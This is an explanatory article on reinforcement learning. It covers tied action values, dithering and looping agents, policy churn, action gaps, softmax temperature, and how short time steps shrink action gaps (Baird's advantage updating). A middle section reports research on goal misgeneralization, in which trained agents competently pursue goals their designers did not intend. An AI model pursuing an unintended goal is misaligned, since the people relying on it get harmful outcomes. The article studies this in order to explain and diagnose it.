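# Ties between value estimates, unstable action choice and the Buridan's ass problem in learned policies

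## What is a tie between actions, and why can it trouble a learned policy?

Buridan's ass is a thought experiment about a donkey that stands exactly halfway between two equal bales of hay. The donkey has no reason to choose one over the other, so it starves. The story is named after Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century French philosopher, although Aristotle had already written of a man who was equally hungry and thirsty. Philosophers have mostly discussed it in connection with free will. Lamport (1984) brought it into computing with *Buridan's Principle*, which argued that no physical device can be guaranteed to make a discrete decision about a continuous input within a fixed time. Lamport also pointed out that indecision does not always mean standing still. A driver who cannot tell whether there is time to cross ahead of a train may start, hesitate, and switch between brake and accelerator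 several times.

A machine that has learned how to act can end up in the driver's position. Suppose an agent stands midway between two rewards and takes a step to the left. From the new spot, its estimates slightly favour the reward on the right, so it turns round. A step later it turns left again, and it keeps reversing without reaching either reward. This agent faces a *tie*, which means that its learned rule gives two actions equal ratings, or ratings so close that a tiny disturbance can reverse their order.

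### The corridor and the basic terms

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error. A small example is enough to explain its vocabulary. An agent moves along a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10, with a reward of 1 at each end. It starts in cell 5, five steps from each reward, and at every step it must move one cell left or right. The episode, meaning one run from start to finish, ends when the agent reaches a reward.

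A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment. In the corridor, it is just the number of the agent's cell. An *observation* is what the agent receives about the state. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, a chapter of an online introduction to the field, explains that an observation may leave things out. With real sensors, it may also be wrong. If the agent is in cell 4 but its sensor reports cell 5, the state is 4, the observation is 5, and the difference is *measurement noise*.

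A *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities over actions. "Left in cells 1 to 5, right in cells 6 to 9" is a complete policy for the corridor. In deep reinforcement learning, the rule is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes. A policy is *memoryless* if its action depends only on the current observation. A memoryless policy treats cell 5 the same way whether the agent came from cell 4 or cell 6, and it has no record of which reward the agent was heading for a moment ago. A network that receives only the current camera image is memoryless, unless it is recurrent and carries information forward from step to step.

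The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each step, here 1 for reaching either end and 0 otherwise. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now is worth 0.81. In the corridor, the discount is the agent's only reason to reach an end sooner, since steps carry no penalty.

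The *action value* Q(s,a) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. For example, Q(4, left) is the value of stepping from cell 4 to cell 3 and then walking to the nearest reward. A trained network only estimates this value, and its estimate is always a little off.

There are two common ways to turn such numbers into behaviour. A *greedy policy* takes the action with the highest estimated value, an operation that mathematicians write as argmax. If left is ahead of right in cell 4 by one part in a million, the greedy policy goes left every time. If the two are exactly equal, both actions are optimal and some arbitrary convention has to settle the matter, such as taking whichever action comes first in the program's list. A *softmax policy* draws its action at random, with probabilities that rise with the scores the network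 gives to each action. For two actions with scores h₁ and h₂, the probability of the first is

P(1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(h₁ − h₂)).

Equal scores give each action a probability of 50 percent. A lead of 0.1 raises the leading action's probability to only about 52.5 percent.

The scores of a softmax policy need not be value estimates. Many systems train two networks, an "actor" that picks the actions and a "critic" that estimates values, and the actor's choices can differ from those the critic's estimates favor. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained such a pair on a video game and then made the wall at the end of each level permeable. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, but the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases where the agent got that far. A tie in the estimated values therefore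 does not guarantee a tie in the action probabilities, so it matters which of the two an experiment measured.

The *action gap* in a state is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. The states where two actions have equal estimated value form the *tie boundary*, and the preferred action changes across it. If the estimates are accurate, the boundary in the corridor is cell 5, with left preferable in lower-numbered cells and right preferable in higher-numbered ones. If the corridor had one cell fewer, numbered 0 to 9, no cell would be tied and the boundary would fall between cells 4 and 5. For a robot on an open floor with two equally good charging points, the boundary is the line of positions equally far from both.

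A small action gap does little harm in a single decision. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) notes that a learner is more likely to confuse two actions when the gap between them is small, but loses little by doing so. Lamport similarly remarked that people are indecisive when either decision would be acceptable.

Choosing the worse of two nearly tied actions loses little if it happens once, but the loss grows if the policy repeats the mistake. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which an agent can eat a slice of cake for a reward of 1, at a fifty percent risk of landing in a permanently bad state, or abstain for no reward. Abstaining has value 0 and eating has value −ε, where ε is tiny and positive. The action gap, which is the difference between these values, is then ε, and an estimation error of about that size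 is enough to make a greedy policy choose cake. But −ε is the value of eating one slice and abstaining ever after, whereas a memoryless greedy policy that eats once will eat every time it faces the choice. Its true value is −ε/(1 − γ/2), or about −1.8ε when the discount factor γ is 0.9. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) makes the general point that the action gap measures the loss from a single departure from the best action, not the difference in value between two policies.

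In the cake example, repetition never quite doubles the loss, because the bad state soon ends the eating. In a corridor, an agent can keep turning back indefinitely. If it turns back once, it arrives two steps late and loses a little reward to discounting, but if it turns back every time, it never arrives and loses the whole reward.

### Three kinds of flip

A *flip* is a change in the chosen action caused by a small change in input, parameters or noise. Flips occur in three different places, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

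Some flips happen when a training update changes the network's parameters. In cell 5, left leads by 0.001 before one update and trails by 0.001 after it, so the greedy action changes although the agent has not moved. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) calls rapid change of this sort across many states *policy churn*. For greedy policies, the paper measures churn as the share of states in which the preferred action differs between one version of the network and the next. Churn stops when training ends, and even during training it can be high without any visible change in behaviour, because the agent may not visit most of the affected states for some time.

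Other flips happen within a single episode, while the parameters stay fixed. The agent's own movement, or noise in its observations, carries it across the tie boundary, as with the agent that turns left, right and left again. The behaviour is called *dithering* when the flips keep cancelling each other and the agent makes little progress towards any target. Schaul and colleagues use the word for a similar jitter, which appears when a training procedure inserts occasional random actions and the next greedy action undoes most of them. An agent at a tie can dither even when no randomness is deliberately added to its actions.

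Finally, flips happen between repeated runs on the same input. A softmax policy in cell 5 with equal scores goes left in about half the runs and right in the rest. Language models are a familiar example. They ordinarily draw each piece of text at random from a distribution, so the same question can get different answers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by giving a fixed model each question or task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, with a new random seed for every attempt.

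The separation matters because any one of these can occur without the others. A softmax agent may go left in one run and right in the next and arrive promptly both times, so the flip between runs doesn't delay it. A deterministic policy that goes left in cell 5 and right in cell 4 will move back and forth between those cells forever, but it will do so identically in every run, so it would look stable to anyone who only compared runs.

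### Neither the wrong goal nor lost competence

When a trained agent does badly in a situation unlike those it trained on, researchers usually ask whether its policy acted incompetently or whether it competently pursued a goal that its designers did not intend. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls the first failure *capability misgeneralization* and the second *goal misgeneralization*.

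The standard example of the second comes from Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent on a game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, then moved the coin elsewhere. The agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses an experiment like this to illustrate how a model can learn the wrong general rule from its training data.

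*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a single agent that failed in both ways. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, usually by following an expert partner. When its view was flipped upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing sensible, which was a failure of capability. When its partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, it competently followed and accumulated negative reward. Getting stuck or acting at random would usually have earned 0 or 1, so the competent failure was also the more damaging one in this setting. Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that an agent capably pursuing a wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent causes harm only by accident.

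An agent that dithers between two targets fits neither description well. Shah and colleagues looked for examples that met three conditions: the model behaves badly in the new setting, it visibly keeps its capabilities, and it scores close to the best possible on some non-trivial task, so that an observer can attribute a goal to it. Suppose an agent trained in corridors with a single reward is placed in one with two. If it shuttles between cells 4 and 5, it meets the first condition and arguably the second, since each step is a proper step towards a real reward. It seems to fail the third, because half of its moves lead away from any single cell one might take as its goal.

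An experiment could test whether the agent's goal is to stay in the middle of the corridor, which it does very well. If one of the rewards is removed and the agent walks straight to the other, it was not trying to stay in the middle, and it had not forgotten how to walk to a reward. The word "non-trivial" is presumably meant to exclude goals like staying in the middle, but it leaves a good deal to judgment, so the experiment is a better way to decide.

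Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal test of whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of a goal or by a "device" following a fixed rule without a goal. In their small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that walked to the goal's former location was goal-directed. A policy that got stuck scored 0.0674. A ditherer would probably score low too, because every reversal counts against any single target, while the rule "left in 5, right in 4" describes the entire path. A low score would be reasonable for the path as a whole but misleading about the individual steps, since each is exactly what a goal-directed agent would do.

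Tests for a specific wrong goal have a related difficulty, because someone has to name the goal first. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores the policy on a substitute goal to check that low reward comes from pursuing that goal and not from incompetence. In one game, where agents need keys to open chests, the substitute goal was hard to define, so the researchers counted the keys an agent was carrying instead. There is no obvious equivalent to count for an agent that dithers. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) does record a separate outcome for episodes in which a maze agent reaches neither of two objects within 200 steps, but this outcome would also include agents that are lost.

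The consistency of the failures also doesn't show whether a policy is dithering or pursuing the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues split a model's errors into bias, which they read as consistent pursuit of the wrong goal, and variance, which is inconsistency from one attempt to the next. A deterministic policy that dithers fails in the same way every time, so its error is all bias, and the method would wrongly attribute that error to pursuit of a wrong goal.

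Something close to this has happened in simulation. Bellemare and colleagues computed policies for riding a bicycle to a goal one kilometre away, using a coarse grid to approximate the values. The first policies that the standard method produced circled the goal forever. This differs from reversing between two targets, and it happened in the task the method was solving rather than in a new one. Still, a rider that stays upright but never arrives is hard to describe as either incompetent or competently doing something else.

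The label for a failure affects which repair one would try. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that plans with two learned components, one predicting the consequences of its actions and the other predicting reward. Better predictions of consequences would probably reduce capability misgeneralization, but if the reward component is biased, they could make goal misgeneralization worse, since the agent would plan more skilfully for the wrong goal. In cell 5 of the corridor, the tie remains even if both components are perfect, because the two rewards are equally good and equally far away. Whether the agent then dithers depends on what its policy does in the cells on either side.

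## How does a small difference in estimated value change what an agent does?

When an agent steps from cell 5 of the corridor into cell 4, the values of going left and right are no longer tied. The agent is now four steps from the left reward and six from the right, so a greedy policy with accurate estimates keeps going left. How accurate the estimates have to be depends on the action gap in cell 4.

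The reward for the agent's next step is not discounted, so a reward n steps away is worth γ^(n−1), where γ is the discount factor. Going left from cell 4 takes four steps and is worth γ^3. Stepping right first puts the agent in cell 5, five steps from either end, so that choice takes six steps in total and is worth γ^5. The gap between the two choices is γ^3 − γ^5, which is 0.139 when γ is 0.9 and 0.019 when γ is 0.99.

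The second figure is small because of the discount factor, and cell 4's position near the middle has little effect on it. In cell 1, right next to the reward, the gap at γ = 0.99 is still only 0.020. A wrong step in any cell delays the reward by two steps, and a discount factor close to 1 reduces the value of a delayed reward only slightly.

### How much error it takes to change a greedy choice

If no estimate is wrong by more than e, then at worst the best action looks e worse than it is and its rival looks e better, so the errors can close a gap of at most 2e. When the true gap is larger than that, the greedy policy still picks the best action. Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* proves this for two actions. Kolomeytsev's *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) proves it for any finite number and adds that a wrong choice loses at most 2e of value in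 that one decision. It also shows that the factor of 2 is exact, by constructing a range of states in which the greedy action changes wherever the gap is below twice the error, and nowhere else.

In cell 4, the estimates can be wrong by up to half the gap without changing the agent's action. At γ = 0.9, half the gap is 0.069, nearly a tenth of the value of going left. At γ = 0.99, it is 0.0097, or one percent of the value. A network that is very accurate by most standards could still choose the wrong action here.

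The condition says when a flip is possible, and its probability depends on how the errors are distributed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, study a family of methods that train a network to estimate action values. They point out that errors can average zero and still change the greedy action, because the choice depends on the difference between two errors. The agent errs when the rival's error exceeds the best action's error by more than the gap. If the two errors are independent and Gaussian, each with standard deviation s, their difference has standard deviation s√2, and the probability of a flip is

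P(flip) = Φ(−gap / (s√2)),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. With no gap at all the probability is 50 percent. It falls to 24 percent when the gap equals s, and to 1.7 percent when the gap is three times s. In cell 4 with s = 0.01, the greedy policy goes the wrong way about 9 percent of the time at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9 the same errors would mislead it less than once in 10^22 choices.

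The 9 percent flip probability at γ = 0.99 assumes that the errors in the two estimates are independent. If the network overrates cell 4 as a whole, both estimates rise together and their order stays the same. With a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, the flip probability drops to less than one in 100,000. A network's average error is therefore a poor guide to how often it flips, unless one also knows how much of that error is shared across actions.

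### Fixed errors and fresh noise

The meaning of "nine percent of the time" depends on whether the estimation error is fixed or redrawn at each step. In a frozen network, one whose parameters no longer change, the estimates for cell 4 are the same on every visit. About 9 percent of separately trained networks then prefer the wrong action in cell 4, and they do so on every visit. If the error is redrawn at each step, for example because the agent estimates values from a handful of random simulations, every agent chooses the wrong action on about 9 percent of its visits.

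Noise that is redrawn at every step does little harm in the corridor. If all the estimates carry independent errors of this kind with s = 0.01, an agent starting in cell 5 at γ = 0.99 takes 5.8 steps on average to reach a reward, compared with 5 for a perfect agent. It sometimes turns back, but it will probably choose correctly the next time it visits the same cell. An agent with a fixed error makes the same choice on every visit, and what happens next depends on the neighbouring cells.

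### What the agent does at an exact tie

In cell 5 the two actions have the same true value, so better estimates cannot separate them. Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Poisson Tangent Limits and Critical Policy Switching for Sampled Bellman Operators*, observe that almost any small change to a problem removes exact ties, but that symmetry produces them systematically. The corridor has a tie because its left half mirrors its right half.

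A program can break a tie with the lowest-index rule, which takes the first of the tied actions in its list, or it can pick among them at random on each visit. With exact values, neither rule delays the agent in the corridor, and it reaches a reward in five steps. If "left" comes first in the list, the lowest-index rule sends every run to the left-hand reward. The random rule sends about half the runs to each end.

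The choice of tie-breaking rule can matter more while the agent is still learning. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested the rules on tasks with several kinds of reward, in which actions with different consequences can have exactly the same overall utility. An agent that chose the tied action with the lowest index settled on an inferior policy in 1,493 fewer trials than one that broke ties at random, or almost 30 percent of all trials. An agent that chose the highest index did nearly as well, with 1,385 fewer. The two fixed rules led to opposite preferences between the optimal policies, so the benefit seems to have come mainly from breaking ties the same way each time rather than from the order of the actions.

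Random choice can still favour one of two tied actions. Dai and Zhang analyse a controller that draws a new random set of candidate actions each time it visits a state and takes the best of them. In one symmetric example with two tied actions, a calculation based on the current decision alone gives each a probability of one half. When the calculation includes where the actions lead, one of them has a probability of 0.75.

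Trained networks seldom need a tie-breaking rule, because two outputs with many decimal places are almost never exactly equal. In cell 5, the network's error, however small, determines which action the agent takes. This is harmless as long as the network gets the next cell right.

### Exact values cannot produce a loop, but slightly wrong ones can

A greedy agent with exact values never turns back in the corridor. The same holds in any task where each action has a single certain outcome, the agent observes the full state, the only reward comes at the end, and that reward is within reach. To see why, write V(s) for the value of the best action in state s. Until the last step there is no immediate reward, so the best action is worth the discounted value of the state s′ that it leads to:

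V(s) = γV(s′), and therefore V(s′) = V(s)/γ.

Since γ is less than 1, the value of the agent's state rises by a factor of 1/γ with every step. In the corridor at γ = 0.99, it rises from 0.961 in cell 5 through 0.970, 0.980 and 0.990 to 1 in the cell beside the reward. The agent can never return to a state, because that state's value would have to be higher than on the first visit, and each state has only one value. A task with finitely many states must therefore end.

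This argument holds even when actions tie, because every tied best action leads to a state of higher value. It does require discounting, because at γ = 1 every cell of the corridor has value 1, so both actions tie everywhere and you can't tell from the values which way leads to a reward. The argument also fails when actions have random outcomes, since the value then rises only on average, and when the observation hides part of the state, which a later section covers.

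Ameloot and Van den Bussche (2015), in *On the convergence of cycle detection for navigational reinforcement learning*, describe the same structure without using numerical values. They sort a task's states into nested layers around the goal. If every state has an action that is sure to lead to an inner layer, the task has a solution without cycles. They note that an agent following an arbitrary fixed policy may cycle forever and never earn a reward. A greedy policy avoids such cycles only to the extent that its value estimates put the layers in the right order.

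Small errors can upset that order. Take γ = 0.99 again and let every estimate in cells 4 and 5 be wrong by 0.01:

| Cell | Action | True value | Error | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | left | 0.9703 | −0.01 | 0.9603 |
| 4 | right | 0.9510 | +0.01 | 0.9610 |
| 5 | left | 0.9606 | +0.01 | 0.9706 |
| 5 | right | 0.9606 | −0.01 | 0.9506 |

The greedy policy now goes left in cell 5 and right in cell 4, producing the endless loop described earlier, although none of the four estimates is off by much more than one percent. Only the errors in cell 4 are needed for this, since the agent would also loop if the values in cell 5 were exact and it chose "left" in a tie.

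These errors were chosen to trap the agent, but random errors would also do so fairly often. Suppose a frozen network has independent Gaussian errors with s = 0.01 for every action in every cell. After leaving cell 5, the agent has to choose correctly in four cells in a row. If any of the four choices is wrong, the agent turns back, meets a cell that sends it forward again, and is stuck. The chance that all four are right is about 71 percent, so roughly 29 percent of agents with such networks would never reach a reward. If noise of the same size were redrawn at every step instead, every agent would reach a reward, on average less than one step late.

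The 29 percent figure is probably too high for real networks, because their errors tend to be similar in neighbouring states. Chen and colleagues argue that in the usual design, which has a shared body and a separate output for each action, estimates for the same action in similar states are more closely linked than estimates for different actions. Suppose a network overrates "right" and underrates "left" by 0.01 in both cell 4 and cell 5. An agent in cell 4 turns round, walks through cell 5, and collects the right-hand reward two steps late. It would get stuck in a loop only if the errors favoured opposite directions in neighbouring cells.

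*Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022) tested a greedy policy that moved to the next state with the best learned value. Because the values were imperfect and could lead the policy into cycles, the researchers ran it both with and without a rule against re-entering visited states. They stopped any run that had not reached the goal within 1,000 steps. They note that adding random noise to the choice of action also helps to avoid cycles, but they left it out because it blurs the results.

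Training can also end with a tie between estimated values when the true values differ. *Learning with Value-Ramp* (2016) gives an example in which, from one state, one action leads towards the reward and another can send the agent round again. After some sequences of early experience, the agent prefers both actions equally, and it can go a long time without reward if it repeatedly picks the wrong one. After other sequences, the better action gets the higher value and the agent never goes round again.

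### Is a small mistake a harmless one?

Choosing the worse of two nearly equal actions once loses little value, which suggests that near-ties do little harm. When the gap between actions is large, small errors in the estimates cannot change the choice. Farahmand uses these two points to explain why agents often perform almost perfectly while their value estimates are still far from correct.

Farahmand's theorem covers tasks with two actions and assumes that near-ties are rare. The probability that the gap between a state's two action values lies between 0 and t must be at most c·t^ζ, where c and ζ are constants and a larger ζ means fewer near-ties. The performance lost by the greedy policy then shrinks in proportion to the worst error raised to the power 1 + ζ, faster than the error itself. Farahmand tested this in a simulated chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95, recomputing the values round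 by round. After k rounds, the worst error had shrunk roughly as γ^k and the loss as γ^(1.85k). At round 100, these factors are about 0.006 and 0.00008.

Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015) argue in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* that noise in value estimates does harm mainly when it is about as large as the gap between the actions' values and neither is small. If the gap is much larger than the noise, the agent rarely confuses the actions, and if it is much smaller, choosing the wrong one loses little value. They note, however, that errors can spread from state to state during learning and make even a clearly inferior action look best.

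The argument has also influenced algorithm design. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* trains a classifier to copy greedy choices and weights each mistake by the estimated action gap. The classifier therefore learns mainly to avoid mistakes that lose a lot of value, while mistakes between nearly equal actions have little effect on its training. According to the paper, counting all mistakes equally can produce surprisingly bad policies.

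The loop between cells 4 and 5 shows what the argument leaves out. Every time the agent turns back in cell 4 it gives up 0.0193, about 2 percent of what the position is worth. The step from cell 5 to cell 4 gives up nothing, since both actions there are optimal. But the agent is back in cell 4 two steps later and makes the same mistake again. Starting from cell 4, the total discounted cost is

0.0193 × (1 + γ^2 + γ^4 + …) = 0.0193 / (1 − γ^2) = 0.97,

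which is the entire value of the starting position. The agent loses everything through a series of mistakes that each cost almost nothing.

A smaller gap does not help if it is small only because of the discount factor. At γ = 0.999 each mistake reduces the value by only 0.002, but the agent makes more mistakes before discounting makes them negligible, and their sum is again the whole value. Whether a gap is "small" in Fox and colleagues' sense therefore depends on how it compares with the state's value multiplied by 1 − γ, roughly the value at stake in a single step, rather than with the state's full value. The same problem arises when an agent decides more often, because each wrong decision then causes a shorter delay.

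Farahmand's theorem accounts for repeated mistakes, whereas the informal version of the argument goes wrong because it considers only one decision. The theorem's proof adds up the loss from mistakes over time, and it requires a finite value for a coefficient that compares how often other policies visit each state with how often the best policy does in the long run. In the corridor, the best policy soon reaches a reward and finishes, while the looping agent stays in cells that the best policy has left for good. The coefficient is therefore infinite, and the theorem gives no guarantee in this case.

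Singh and Yee's *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* gives a more general guarantee that does cover loops. If no action value is wrong by more than e, a greedy policy loses at most 2e/(1 − γ) from any starting state. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* give a short proof. Let L be the largest loss from any state. The greedy choice in that state loses at most 2e immediately, and from the next state onwards the agent loses at most L, discounted by γ. So L ≤ 2e + γL, and rearranging gives the bound. This equals the total discounted loss from losing 2e at every step.

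For e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because an agent in the corridor can earn at most 1. For e = 0.001, the bound is 0.2, but the actual loss is zero. A greedy policy loses nothing as long as the errors stay below 0.0097, because it chooses correctly in every cell (in cell 5, either choice is right). The bound grows linearly with e, but the worst-case loss jumps from 0 to 1 just above 0.0097.

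A policy can lose very little value and still fail completely at the task its designer intended. Singh and Yee warn that when the discount factor is low, a policy that never reaches the goal may score almost as well as one that goes straight there. With γ = 0.5, a reward five steps away is worth only 0.06, so an agent that loops forever loses only 0.06.

The argument from small gaps is still sound in many situations. One is when the agent makes a choice only once, because each action commits it to a different path. If an agent in cell 4 wrongly turns right and keeps going, it arrives two steps late and loses 0.019 in total. Another is when the number of decisions is limited. In Kolomeytsev's setting, an episode ends after H steps, so even an agent that makes a mistake at every step loses at most 2eH.

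A fixed error still causes a loss when the number of steps is limited. Kolomeytsev gives a three-step task in which the scores used to choose actions are permanently wrong by a small amount η, while every other part of the learning process is perfect. The loss settles just below 2γη and never reaches zero, even with further training.

Fresh noise also tends to be harmless, as long as it leaves the agent more likely to move forward than back. In all these cases, the harm depends on the size of the gap multiplied by the number of wrong choices the agent makes, with later mistakes discounted. Bellemare and colleagues address the problem with learning rules that widen the gap.

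### When the action probabilities are nearly equal

A softmax policy with equal scores chooses left or right by the toss of a fair coin. If this were true only in cell 5, it would cost nothing. If the scores are almost equal in every cell, the agent wanders at random. Let T(k) be the average number of steps it needs from cell k. It takes one step and is then equally likely to be in either neighbouring cell, so

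T(k) = 1 + ½T(k − 1) + ½T(k + 1).

T is zero at both ends, so the solution is T(k) = k(10 − k). From cell 5 the agent needs 25 steps on average, while a direct walk takes 5. A fair random walk takes d^2 steps on average to get d cells away in either direction, so from the middle of a corridor ten times as long, the agent would need 2,500 steps on average, while a direct walk would take 50.

The wandering agent eventually arrives, but slowly. At γ = 0.99, its expected discounted reward from cell 5 is about 0.80, compared with 0.96 for a perfect agent and zero for the greedy agent caught in the loop. Heavier discounting makes the delay reduce the reward more. At γ = 0.9, the random walk yields 0.21 out of a possible 0.66.

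How close to random a softmax policy is depends on its *temperature*, a positive number τ that divides the scores before the policy converts them into probabilities. If the scores are action values, the better of two actions has probability

1 / (1 + exp(−gap/τ)).

Fox and colleagues use the inverse of the temperature and start from a reference policy, which can be uniform. Their agent stays close to the reference at a high temperature and becomes greedy as the temperature falls. They lower the temperature during training because they consider early estimates too noisy to justify committing firmly to one action.

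Whether a temperature is high or low depends on the gaps between the scores. The table shows the effect of different temperatures in the corridor at γ = 0.99, if the scores are the exact action values.

| Temperature | Chance of the better action in cell 4 | Average steps from cell 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 24.2 |
| 0.1 | 54.8% | 18.8 |
| 0.01 | 87.3% | 6.3 |
| 0.001 | over 99.99% | 5.0 |

At a temperature of 1, the agent knows the values exactly but barely uses them. At 0.1, it still takes nearly four times as long as necessary. With γ = 0.9, the gap between the action values in cell 4 is seven times larger, and at the same temperature of 0.1 the agent chooses the better action 80 percent of the time. Changing the discount factor without adjusting the temperature can therefore turn a fairly decisive policy into a nearly random one.

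Randomness can also help an agent overcome wrong estimates. Suppose a softmax policy uses the faulty values that trapped the greedy agent between cells 4 and 5, with exact values everywhere else. At a temperature of 0.01, it reaches a reward in about 8 steps on average. In cell 4 the wrong action's value is higher by only 0.0007, which is small compared with the temperature, so the agent soon steps left by chance. At a temperature of 0.0001, the same difference makes the agent turn back about a thousand times before it gets past cell 4, and reaching a reward takes around 2,000 steps.

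## Why do the differences shrink when an agent decides more often?

So far, the agent in the corridor has made one decision per cell. Suppose it walks at one cell per second and can now change direction every half second. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, deciding twice as often halves the action gap at position 4, from 0.0193 to 0.0097, because a wrong step now delays the reward by one second instead of two.

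Let h be the number of seconds between decisions. A wrong step delays the reward by 2h seconds, so the gap at position 4 is γ^(4−h) − γ^(4+h), or very nearly 0.0193h. The table shows how this affects a greedy policy if the errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.01 for every h and are uncorrelated between actions.

| Time between decisions | Action gap at position 4 | Chance of a wrong choice |
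|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.0193 | 9% |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.0097 | 25% |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.0019 | 45% |
| 0.01 seconds | 0.0002 | 49% |

There is no reason to expect the network's errors to shrink along with the gap. The network still has to represent values between about 0.95 and 1 across the corridor, and consulting it more often doesn't improve its fit. At h = 0.01, the action values are nearly tied everywhere, even right beside a reward.

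Each wrong choice also does less harm, but the agent makes more choices per second. If the errors are redrawn at every decision, the agent takes an average of 5.8 seconds to walk from the middle to a reward at h = 1, about 9 seconds at h = 0.5 and about 41 seconds at h = 0.1. With a frozen network, the agent may never arrive. It has to choose correctly at four positions in a row at h = 1 and nine at h = 0.5, so the share of networks that get it to a reward falls from 71 percent to about 8 percent. The 8 percent figure assumes that errors at neighbouring positions are independent, which becomes less realistic as the positions get closer together.

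### Why the gap is proportional to the time step

Suppose the agent earns reward at a rate of r(s,a) per second, and action a changes the state at a speed of F(s,a). If the agent holds a for h seconds, it earns about h·r(s,a) and the state moves by about h·F(s,a). Writing V′(s) for the slope of the value function at s, this gives

Q(s,a) ≈ V(s) + h · [r(s,a) + V′(s)·F(s,a) + V(s)·ln γ].

V(s) is the same for every action. The action matters only through r and F, and h multiplies both. The difference between two actions' values is therefore proportional to h, and in every state it shrinks to zero as h does. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) prove this in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* and conclude that Q-learning, the standard method for learning action values from experience, has no counterpart in continuous time.

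The proof assumes that the value changes smoothly with the state. Tallec and colleagues give an exception, in which a motor has to swing a pendulum upright. The best policy lifts the pendulum directly from some positions, but has to swing it back and forth first from others. The value jumps at the border between these two sets of positions, so the choice of action there matters however short the time step is.

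The formula also assumes a discount factor of γ per second, or γ^h per decision. An agent that kept a factor of 0.99 per decision would become short-sighted as h shrinks: at h = 0.01, it would value a reward one second away at only 37 percent of its full value. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode Transitions* (2026) adjusts the discount to keep the agent's horizon fixed in physical time, and notes that with short steps, many more actions compete for credit over the same period.

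A softmax policy based on action values also becomes more random as h shrinks. At a temperature of 0.01, its chance of taking the better action at position 4 falls from 87 percent at h = 1 to 55 percent at h = 0.1. If both actions are equally likely, the random walk from the middle to a reward takes 25 seconds on average at h = 1 and 250 seconds at h = 0.1. Tallec and colleagues prove that as h approaches zero, an agent that keeps redrawing its action moves at the average velocity of those actions. In the corridor that average is zero, so the agent stays in the middle, like Buridan's ass.

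### Baird's remedy

Baird had already identified this problem in *Advantage Updating* (1993), a technical report for the US Air Force. One wrong action in a long sequence usually has little effect on the total reward, so the values of different actions in the same state are close together. The values of distant states can be far apart, so if one function represents both, a small fitting error can change which action looks best.

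Baird's solution was to learn two functions separately. One is the value V(s), and the other is the *advantage*, which is the difference between an action's value and the best action's value, divided by the time step:

A(s,a) = [Q(s,a) − V(s)] / h.

The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for the others, and the policy takes the action with the highest advantage. In the corridor, the advantage of going right at position 4 stays near −0.0193 however small h becomes.

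Baird compared this method, *advantage updating*, with Q-learning on a simple control problem. The state is a single number x, the action u sets how fast x changes, and the penalty is x² + u² per unit of time. One hundred copies of each learner ran until the average error in their policies fell below 0.001.

| Time step | Steps needed by Q-learning | Steps needed by advantage updating |
|---|---|---|
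| 1 | 382 | 196 |
| 0.1 | 239 | 214 |
| 0.01 | 1,003 | 216 |
| 0.0001 | 96,764 | 216 |
| 0.0000003 | 34,678,545 | 216 |

The last figure for Q-learning comes from only ten copies because the simulations took so long. The setup otherwise favored Q-learning, since Baird tuned its learning rate more carefully than those of advantage updating. But both methods could represent the correct answer exactly, because the true functions and the learners' approximations were all quadratic. The experiment therefore shows that short steps make Q-learning slow, but it doesn't test what happens when a network cannot fit the values exactly.

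*Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game* (Harmon, Baird and Klopf, 1994) reports a more serious failure of Q-learning in a simulated game between a missile and a plane. Q-learning could not converge when the time steps were short, whereas advantage updating converged at every step length.

### Tests with deep networks

Tallec and colleagues built a deep-learning version of Baird's method, Deep Advantage Updating. One network estimates V, another estimates A, and the estimated action value is V + hA. They compared it with two widely used methods, DQN and DDPG. DQN trains a network to estimate the value of each action in a fixed list. DDPG handles continuous actions, such as the force of a motor, and trains a second network to choose them.

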